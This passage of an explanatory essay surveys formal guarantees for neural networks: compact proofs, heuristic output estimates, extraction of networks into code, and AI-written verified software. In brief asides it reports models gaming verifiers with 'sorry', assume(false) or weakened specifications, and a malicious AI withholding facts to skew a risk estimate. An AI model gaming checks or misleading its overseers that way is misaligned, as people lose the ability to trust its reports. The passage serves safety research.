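$$F(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[F(a,a)+F(b,b)\big]$$

So if the network is right about [12, 50, 12, 20] and [33, 50, 33, 20], it must also be right about [12, 50, 33, 20]. The proof therefore never has to check inputs with four different numbers separately. That leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, each with a few possible numbers of copies. The proof accounts for order by assuming the worst order in every case.

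Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, a four-millionth of what brute force needs, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The guarantee is lower than the network's actual accuracy because one failed check counts against many inputs. If the network gets 49, 50, 49, 49 wrong, the proof must also count 3, 50, 49, 49 as wrong, although 50 should win there by almost 6 points. The advantage over brute force grows quickly with the length of the input. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would have to cover about $10^{36}$ inputs, while the cubic proof would take only about 25 times as many operations as before.

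A still shorter proof can't check numbers three at a time, so it has to use more of the interpretation. A number five below the largest gets only about 0.2% of the largest number's attention weight. The proof can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst copying result among them. Because the direct path is weak, the proof can also calculate that path's worst effect over all last numbers once, instead of separately for each largest number.

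However, worst cases taken separately can contradict each other. Suppose $f=-10y$ and $g=10y+z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −1 or 1. The lowest value of $f$ is −10, at $y=1$, and the lowest value of $g$ is −1, at $y=0$. Adding them gives a bound of −11, but $f+g$ equals $z$, which never falls below −1. Moving the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $10y$, into $f$ before taking the two minima gives a bound of −1. With this trick, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% in about $2^{21}$ operations, compared with 34.9% without it.

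The remaining strategies rely on the 64-by-64 table of attention scores being almost a single column multiplied by a single row. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so the proof can use this pattern and put a bound on the rest of the table.

| Strategy | What it adds | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separates attention, copying and direct path | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
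| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get little attention, and the direct path is weak | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Simple pattern for attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | Simple pattern for the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank, both | Both patterns | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | A cheaper bound on the rest of the attention scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
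| Quadratic attention, low-rank direct path | The same, with the pattern for the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The strategies below the sub-cubic proof save almost no computation on a network of this size. They handle attention or the direct path more efficiently, but all of them still multiply out the copying matrices, because Gross and colleagues found no more efficient way to bound that part. The researchers note that this is also the part whose workings they understand least.

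The proved accuracy also depends on how carefully the proof bounds what a pattern leaves out. A cruder bound on the rest of the direct path lowers the proved accuracy to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, probably those in which all four numbers are the same.

None of these figures guarantees safety. The cubic proof leaves almost 800,000 inputs uncovered, and an attacker would need only one. Engineers could apply the method to any score they can define formally, such as a measure of harm instead of accuracy, but for harm they would need a bound very close to 100%.

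### Errors that compound

Gross and colleagues consider "compounding structureless errors" the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. An explanation always leaves out something that looks like noise. If nobody knows how the noise from different parts combines, a proof has to allow for the worst case.

They ran into this even in their one-layer network. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. When they multiplied the matrices first and then replaced the product with the simple pattern, the error was small. To avoid the multiplication, they also tried replacing each matrix with its own simple pattern. Each of these errors was small too, but in the worst case they combined into an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the bound on accuracy worthless.

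Even for a single neuron, the worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 of the neuron's weights, each 0.01 or −0.01, and each input to those weights is 1 or −1. For random inputs, the omitted part usually adds up to about $0.01\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.3$ in size. If the right answer leads by 2, random inputs would overturn it less than once in a billion times. But an attacker who can set the inputs can make the omitted part add up to $0.01\times1000=10$ by matching each input's sign to that of its weight.

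The worst case is a real danger here. It was not one in the table of attention scores, because the weights are fixed and their errors mostly cancel. But confirming that they cancel required multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

This is a serious problem for physics-style theories. Physicists can ignore the possibility that all the air in a room will gather in one half of it, because that is extremely unlikely. Their theories of neural networks also tend to leave out details that average out in typical cases. A proof can leave out a detail only if it bounds the detail's effect. Exact symmetries don't have this problem, because they hold for every input, including the worst one.

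### A symmetry that shortens a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a symmetry in this way in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and doing one permutation after another gives the same result as a single permutation. There are 120 permutations of five objects. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to output the combination of any two of these permutations.

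In their explanation, the score a network gives to answer $z$ for inputs $x$ and $y$ depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$. For the right answer, this is always the permutation that changes nothing. (Modular addition works much the same way, with scores that depend only on $a+b-c$.) If a network has exactly this symmetry, all 14,400 pairs of inputs are equivalent, so running the network on one pair is enough to check them all.

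A trained network has the symmetry only approximately, so the verifier uses the interpretation to build an idealised network and calculates the right answer's lead in it. The verifier then bounds the difference between the real and idealised scores for each pair, and counts the pairs for which the lead exceeds this bound. A wrong interpretation can lower the resulting bound on accuracy but can't make it false. An untrusted AI could therefore supply the interpretation, much as Tegmark and Omohundro would let one supply a proof.

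The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and gave a bound of 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a bound of 0% didn't fit the explanation. In some, a direction that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and others lacked some neurons the algorithm requires. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

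### Proof length as a test of an explanation

Such failures are useful because they expose gaps in an explanation that sounds convincing. Episode *40* of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Jason Gross, presents proof as a way to benchmark interpretability, because a good explanation should help prove something about the model. Gross and colleagues measured how much each explanation left unexplained by counting the free parameters still to be filled in from observation. Brute force leaves about $2^{30}$ of them, the cubic proof $2^{14}$ and the shorter proofs $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention scores followed the simple pattern more closely, though the relationship was weak.

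Wu and colleagues compared their explanation with an earlier one, which held that each neuron responds equally to all permutations in certain families, called cosets. Its proponents had supported it with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results still supported the explanation. By contrast, the proof based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

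The coset explanation still describes individual neurons correctly, but it leaves out too much about how they work together. People also have to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and their choices may make the bound more pessimistic than necessary. A good bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, while a bad one is only weak evidence against it. Proof length is also only one possible measure of simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, describes compact proofs as one of the early attempts to measure simplicity and treats the choice of measure as an open question.

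The same test showed that even modular addition, the field's best-studied example, was less well understood than it seemed. Earlier researchers knew what went into the ReLU neurons and what came out, but they had established the connection by trying all the inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the step for networks that use the pizza method with modulus 59. With $w$ as the frequency of a circle and $\phi$ as the phase of a neuron, the neurons together approximate

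$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under this curve. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so we can use the widths and positions of the rectangles to calculate an upper bound on the error. One calculation covers all $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

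For the four frequencies in their main network, Yip and colleagues proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose partly because it ignores cancellation. Where the rectangles overlap next to a gap, the two errors largely offset each other, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to prove by how much. The bound covers only the error of one step, not the network's accuracy.

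Another option is to change the network. *Evaluating Explanations* lists as forthcoming a paper by Louis Jaburi, Gross and two colleagues on fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation, as a step towards scaling compact proofs. Training away the part that an explanation leaves out would reduce the noise itself. Similar training makes image classifiers easier to verify but less accurate, so engineers would have to check how the change affects a network's abilities. The resulting proof would also apply only to the altered network.

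### From one layer to a language model

For each of these proofs, people had to study a particular network and write an argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this for language models. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

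The recipe follows the error from layer to layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the bound on the difference between the real and the rebuilt activations at layer $l$. If the layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor $K_l$, and the features add a new error of at most $\delta_l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

If each layer multiplies the error bound by 3 and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound compounds from 0.04 after two layers to about 295 after ten. The method gives a useful bound for a single layer of ReLU neurons, but not for the whole model used in the experiments, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories.

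Much of the new error arises at neurons that receive input from several features. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron outputs 1, but treating the features separately gives 3 + 0 = 3, because the neuron outputs 0 for a negative input. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder rebuilt the activations almost as well.

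In one test on the middle layer, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. A crosscoder trained with the penalty then retained 63% of the performance that its full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. So it may be possible to train features that suit proofs better. But the researchers worked out the interactions only for the ReLU layers, and a proof would also need them for attention and normalisation.

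### Estimates that presume independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, is developing a method for giving such guarantees.

In the earlier example, a car has two obstacle detectors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand. From this alone, we can prove only that they both miss the same obstacle at most once in a thousand. For a heuristic estimate, we presume the misses are independent until someone shows otherwise, which gives one in a million. If we then learn that both detectors were trained on the same data, the estimate has to rise. Noise that would ruin a proof is much less of a problem for such an estimate, because we presume that unrelated errors mostly cancel.

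The newest results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of ordinary neurons without attention. The task is to estimate its average output over random inputs without running it on any of them.

For a single neuron, this takes one line. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, $3x_1+4x_2$ is also normal, with standard deviation 5. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2)$ is therefore $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 2. Sampling would take about 21,000 inputs to get within 1% of the exact value in a typical run.

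In deeper layers, the inputs to the neurons are no longer exactly normally distributed. The ARC team describes them with cumulants, which include the means and covariances as well as higher-order terms that measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer and leaves out those above a chosen order. It uses the weights of one particular network, whereas physicists have often studied wide random networks by averaging over all possible weights.

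The team proved that its best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, at least when the target error is small. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, enough neurons per layer, and activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLU is not. In experiments with 256 ReLU neurons per layer, the squared error for the same computation was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

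The results for rare events matter most for safety. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, the algorithm estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling can't give a useful estimate for events this rare, because 5,695 runs would almost never include one. The algorithm outperformed the other methods the team tried, except on events rarer than about one in 50 million. The team hopes developers could eventually use such estimates to train a network to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training. In a first trial, the team used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

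These networks, however, were untrained and had random weights. Presuming independence is most reasonable for such networks, because training makes weights depend on one another. For trained networks, the team wants to separate the structure that training created from a remainder that is still effectively random, and it expects to need the training history to do this. Mechanistic interpretability could perhaps identify the structure, and a heuristic estimate could deal with the noise that no one can explain. The team also needs a formal description of the inputs, which exists for chess positions but not for conversations with a chatbot.

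The team conjectures that reasoning about a network's mechanism can always match sampling or any other method of estimation, if one knows how the network's weights came about. This conjecture, which the team acknowledges is bold, would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

Even if the conjecture is true, an estimate gives weaker assurance than a proof. The team's theorem limits the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for a particular network can still be far off. It would not meet level 9 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires a sound bound. Training a network to lower its estimated risk could also favour weights for which the estimate is too low, another case of Goodhart's law. Even a correct estimate of how likely a rare failure is applies only if nobody is choosing inputs to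 cause it.

The biggest drawback of heuristic estimates is that they are harder to trust than proofs. A malicious AI can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem, but it could produce a misleading heuristic estimate by not mentioning that the two detectors learned from the same data.

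## Rewriting a trained network as readable code

If an explanation of a network is incomplete, any proof about the network that relies on it is weaker. Engineers can largely avoid this problem by writing the explanation as code and running that code instead of the network. The code may be less capable than the network if the two differ, but a proof about the code still holds. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark urged developers to do this with their most powerful networks. He said that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than send him up to steer the rocket.

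### Extracting an adder

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the route from examples to code for small networks. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and pass a few numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i)$$

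In binary addition, $x_i$ is a pair of bits, one from each number, starting with the lowest bits, and $y_i$ is the corresponding bit of the sum. The hidden state $h_i$ is the network's only record of earlier bits.

MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that can learn the task. It trains larger and larger networks, each from five random starts, until one makes no mistakes on 65,536 test examples, and then narrows down the smallest size that works. A hidden state of two numbers was enough for binary addition, while the most demanding task in the study needed 81.

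MIPS next simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights give the same outputs, and training usually ends with a messy one. MIPS looks for a set that makes the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, MIPS turned a network that adds the last five numbers in a list into a program full of constants such as 483 and 190. The simplified weights gave a program that stored the five numbers and added them.

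MIPS then turns the hidden state into bits or integers. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states of the adder, the points fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. There are 24 ways to match clusters to combinations, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the output and the other the carry. For four bits, there would be about $2\times10^{13}$ ways, so this search is practical only for a few bits. In tasks with integers, the hidden states tend to lie on a grid, and MIPS has to find its spacing. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

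At this point the network is just a lookup table, with eight rows for the possible combinations of the carry and the two input bits. The last step is to find a short formula for each column. Swapping the three bits never changes the result, so only the number of 1s among them matters:

| Number of 1s | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

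With clearer variable names, the core of the resulting Python program is

```
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    output.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
    carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

where `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts with the lowest bits, 1 and 1, and gives 0 with a carry of 1. The next bits are 1 and 0, which with the carry give 0 and another carry. In the third position only the carry is left, so the output is 1 and the sum is 100, or 4. This is the textbook method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder, and MIPS found it from examples alone.

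### The benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which required turning one or two lists of whole numbers into another list. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, an example of each task and three attempts to write a program for it. A task counted as solved only if the program was always right. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30.

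| | GPT-4 solved | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved include binary addition and three simulations of Newton's laws of motion. Only GPT-4 found programs for tracking the largest number seen so far and for recognising palindromes.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways MIPS fails. Sometimes the hidden states are too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong and no formula fits it exactly, though a person can often still see the right one. In other cases the network stores information in a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't express in bits or integers. This happened when the task was to find the most frequent number in a list.

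The scores are weak evidence of which method is better. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn, which favours MIPS. The networks also trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps, while GPT-4 had to guess each rule from a pair of ten-item lists. GPT-4 found programs for the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not for the last two or three, so luck evidently played a part.

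The comparison is also out of date. Most of the 62 tasks take a line or two of code, and current language models write far harder programs, so they would probably solve most of the tasks given enough examples. That leaves little reason to train a network and rewrite it as code when a task has a known solution. MIPS would still be useful if a network had found an algorithm that isn't in any language model's training data, but the benchmark contains no such case.

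### Symbolic regression and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

For integer formulas that aren't linear, MIPS uses a search routine from AI Feynman, the program from Tegmark's group that recovered 100 physics formulas. The routine tries every expression of up to six symbols until one fits. Searching for a formula that fits data is called symbolic regression. The number of candidates grows rapidly with expression length, so AI Feynman also looks for symmetries that reduce the number of variables.

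A longer formula can almost always fit the data a little better, so the program has to decide when to stop. PySR, a widely used tool by Miles Cranmer of Cambridge, keeps the best formula of each length and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score}_j=-\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{length}_j-\text{length}_{j-1}}$$

Suppose that going from 5 symbols to 7 cuts the loss from 0.1 to 0.001, and that going from 7 to 15 halves it. The 7-symbol formula scores 2.3 and the 15-symbol formula scores 0.09, so PySR picks the one with 7 symbols.

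Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, applied PySR to parts of trained networks. They trained networks on the motion of particles under four different forces, and recovered the correct force law each time. This was possible because, by design, one component of each network could only calculate the effect of one particle on another. If there are a million candidate formulas for that component and a million for the rest of the network, searching them separately means considering two million formulas instead of a trillion pairs.

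Without such a design, the network may not contain the law. In 2025 work that Tan and colleagues cite, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on planetary orbits. The transformers predicted the orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's.

Extraction can also improve on the network. Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced its central part with formulas. The original network was more accurate on the training path, but the formulas had a much lower error over 200 new paths. A formula may also copy a network's mistakes. To describe how a small Llama model adds three-digit numbers, PySR selected a formula with strange correction terms, even though plain $x_0+x_1$ was among its candidates. The correction terms are needed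 to understand the model, but a calculator would be better without them.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which Ziming Liu, Tegmark and others introduced in 2024, aim to make the formulas easier to see. Each connection in a KAN has its own adjustable curve instead of a single weight, and the neurons only add. The design comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded region has the form

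$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

where every $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ is a function of one variable. For positive numbers, for example, $x_1x_2=\exp(\ln x_1+\ln x_2)$. A researcher who finds two curves shaped like logarithms leading into one shaped like an exponential can write down the product. But the theorem allows extremely jagged curves, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise them. In practice KANs use more layers than the theorem requires, in the hope that the curves will be smooth.

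In 2024, Runpeng Yu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore compared KANs with ordinary networks that were similar in size or in the computation they used. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and audio, and KANs did better only at fitting formulas. KANs therefore look useful for scientific problems with a short formula, but there is little reason to expect them to make language models readable.

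### From recurrent networks to transformers

Language models are transformers, and two papers from 2026 extract programs from small ones. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture to make extraction easier. In their Discrete Transformer, an attention head ends up copying one number from one position, and each small arithmetic unit typically reads only two numbers, so PySR can find a formula for it. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS by the same count. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped spring, which MIPS can't do. But the program for binary addition was only 99% accurate, which may be good enough for an explanation but means no one can prove that it adds correctly.

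*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to convert ordinary transformers into programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method first translates the network into an equivalent program, assuming that the network's normalisation steps are close to linear, and then removes everything that hardly affects the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the translation had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. Those lines count how often each character has appeared and output the most frequent one.

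The method worked mainly for networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they found networks that handled the longer inputs, and they extracted a program in every case. They failed on the other three tasks. They also tested the method on 17 simple artificial languages and found networks that generalised for 14 of them. They extracted programs for nine of those 14 languages and for none of the other three.

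They counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs. This is good evidence that the network uses roughly that algorithm, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the other 10%. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that it contains simple programs for some individual tasks.

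Two other attempts replaced parts of actual language models. Tan and colleagues compressed the activations of a layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 32 numbers and fitted eight formulas to predict a compressed version of the layer's output. Replacing one of the model's 28 layers of this kind raised its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, by 0.44. Replacing four raised the loss by about 10%. Most of the damage came from the compression rather than the formulas, so 32 numbers are evidently too few to capture everything a layer does.

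Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write short Python programs that predict where an attention head will look. The whole library cost about $150. They scored each program by how much its attention overlapped with the head's:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum\min(A,\hat A)}{\sum\max(A,\hat A)}$$

If a head puts 80% of its attention on one token and 20% on another, a program that puts all its attention on the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

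That is less impressive than it sounds, because models can do without many of their heads. In TinyLlama, a smaller model, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. Hayes and colleagues think the easiest heads to imitate mostly attend to a token that carries little information. In GPT-2 and Llama, however, replacing heads did less harm than deleting them at every level tested, so the programs capture something the models use. But the programs replace only the calculation of which tokens a head attends to. The calculation of what information the head passes on, and the rest of the model, remain neural.

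### Can a large model's knowledge become code?

Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write programs, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He expects a system close to superintelligence to be very good at analysing and exporting its knowledge.

Some evidence supports his view. Networks that generalise have been easier to turn into code than networks that rely on memorised patterns, and more capable models may generalise better. Hayes and colleagues showed that language models have become good enough at programming to help with the extraction. If neural networks are powerful because of how they learn rather than how they run, as Tegmark and Omohundro argue, then replacing them with code loses nothing essential.

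The weak point is the assumption that the knowledge has a manageable description, which most possible tables of data lack. There are $2^n$ possible tables of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one table in $2^k$ has a program that saves more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Language is far from random, so much of it must be compressible, but part of what remains is exceptions that a program has to list. The English past tense, for example, has a short rule, "add -ed", and about 200 irregular verbs.

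Tegmark would move such facts into a database, which seems reasonable for verbs and capital cities. The right approach is much less clear for the ability to recognize sarcasm, which is neither a list of facts nor, as far as anyone knows, a short algorithm. People can recognize sarcasm but can't write down how they do it, even though they are the intelligent systems in Tegmark's example. Programmers spent decades writing rules for translation, and learned networks now translate better than those rules did.

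The conjecture is also hard to test because nobody has said how to measure a fraction of knowledge. Average loss is a poor measure because it barely changes when a model loses a rarely used skill, such as recognising a rare disease. Extraction works at small scale for narrow tasks with a clear rule. Attempts on language models so far have replaced only a few parts and made the models noticeably worse. No one has turned a whole language model, even a small one, into readable code that performs about as well.

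### What the code leaves to prove

Readable code makes a proof easier, but someone still has to write the specification and find the proof. The adder shows how much the interpretation helps. Let $S_i$, $T_i$ and $Y_i$ be the numbers formed by the lowest $i$ bits of the two inputs and the output, and let $b_i$ be the carry after $i$ steps. The program is correct if, at every step,

$$Y_i+2^i b_i=S_i+T_i$$

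At the start, everything is zero. In each step, the output bit $y$ and the new carry satisfy $y+2b_{i+1}=b_i+c+d$, as each row of the table confirms. It follows that

$$Y_{i+1}+2^{i+1}b_{i+1}=Y_i+2^i(b_i+c+d)=S_{i+1}+T_{i+1}$$

So the program adds numbers of any length correctly, provided the loop runs long enough and the last carry is kept. The proof would be hard to find without knowing that the second bit is the carry.

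Michaud and colleagues converted their adder from Python to Dafny and had Dafny check a proof that it is correct for all pairs of ten-bit numbers (ignoring the last carry). There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also have tried them all. The proof covers the Dafny version, so someone has to make sure that version does the same as the Python original.

Even a correct program may not be safe to use. One of the programs that MIPS extracted simulates a falling object with two variables, $a$, which starts at 72, and $b$, which starts at 513. These starting values make sense once $72-a$ is read as the object's velocity and $b-513$ as its position. A few lines of algebra then prove that the program follows the equations of the task exactly. But those equations leave out air resistance, so a proof about a real falling object would also need a world model of how much the air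 affects the fall.

The specification doesn't have to describe the method, which is important if the network has discovered a new one. For Bengio's rocket, it could require the craft to reach the docking port at less than 10 centimetres per second. A program that detects sarcasm has no such specification, so there would be nothing precise to prove even if its code were perfectly readable.

*BlockCert* (2025), which proposes certificates for extracted pieces of transformers, observes that researchers rarely package interpretability results so that others can verify them. For the adder, a program of about a dozen lines, people hand-wrote the specification and all the annotations that Dafny needed. Michaud and colleagues named automating that work as one of the next steps.

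## Having AI write software with a proof

When a task has a specification, engineers can give it to a language model, ask for a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and use a proof checker to accept or reject the result. They may then not need to train a network and extract its algorithm. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this method vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal description and nobody proves anything about it. Tegmark is a co-author, and the method follows his and Omohundro's rule that an AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker.

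If a model's programs pass the checker on 30% of tasks, the user gets no program for the other 70%, but doesn't get a wrong one either. Without a checker, a user whose model gets 95% of tasks right still has to find out which 5% are wrong.

### The cost by hand

The seL4 kernel shows how much work such proofs used to take. A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the memory and what each program may do. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group proved 7,500 lines of the C code correct with 200,000 lines of hand-written proof, or about 27 lines for each line of code. The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly 20 of them went into the proof, though almost half of those 20 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

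The main theorem is that the C code does only what a much shorter abstract specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it eventually returns. Other people's use of the kernel and work on a second version had uncovered 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144.

At a rate of 7,500 lines per 20 person-years, a million-line program would take about 2,700 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to length.

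### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications in the languages Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which adds proofs to the programming language Rust. They took some from existing verification benchmarks and removed the programs and proofs. Language models wrote others from programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and also translated many specifications from one language into another.

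One task is to write the binary adder that MIPS extracted from a neural network. If $N(s)$ is the number that a list of bits $s$ stands for, with the lowest bit first, the program has to satisfy

$$N(\mathrm{add}(s,t))=N(s)+N(t)$$

and return only zeros and ones. The model receives this specification with gaps where the program and the proof belong. It fills them in, and a script looks for attempts to cheat before the verifier runs. If something fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts on most tasks and ten on the group that includes the adder.

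The script is necessary because models do generate code that could pass the verifier without being proved correct. In Lean, `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and in Dafny and Verus, `assume(false)` introduces a contradiction, from which anything follows. A model could also change the specification to one that every program meets. A subtler problem is that the specification can reveal a program that meets it. For the adder, a Lean program could convert both lists to ordinary numbers, add them with Lean's own addition and convert the result back. This is correct but useless if the aim was to build the addition routine.

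Nine models, which Bursuc and colleagues used without special training, gave these results:

| Language | Tasks tested | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | about 2,300 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | about 2,200 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | about 2,400 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so a single model would not reach them. Adding an informal description of the task made no significant difference. The models usually had little trouble writing the program but struggled with the proof.

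Part of the gap between Dafny and Lean comes from how much of the proof the model has to write. Dafny passes most of the reasoning to a large automatic solver, and the model only has to supply hints. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof in more detail, but a small kernel checks every step. Dafny, which has the best score, therefore also requires the most trust in its tools. Another likely reason for the gap, according to Bursuc and colleagues, is that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics and have seen little code verification in it.

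They also measured progress on an easier task, in which the model receives a finished Dafny program and only has to add the hints that let the verifier accept it. On 782 such programs, the best result in June 2024 was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. The paper reports a rise to 96% in just over a year, but that figure again combines several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, which is a fairer comparison and still fast progress.

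Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark have solutions of fewer than 100 lines. Programs in real use contain many functions that depend on one another, and changing one means repairing proofs. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) therefore also uses a second benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which a model completes and repairs Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

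An experienced user can also get better results from a model than a benchmark script does. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert in formal methods reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps on its own, which he found very surprising, though he still had to act as its "project manager".

### Proofs about software in use

By October 2026, language models could prove properties of whole software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint study with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier led the work on compact proofs about neural networks, co-wrote it.

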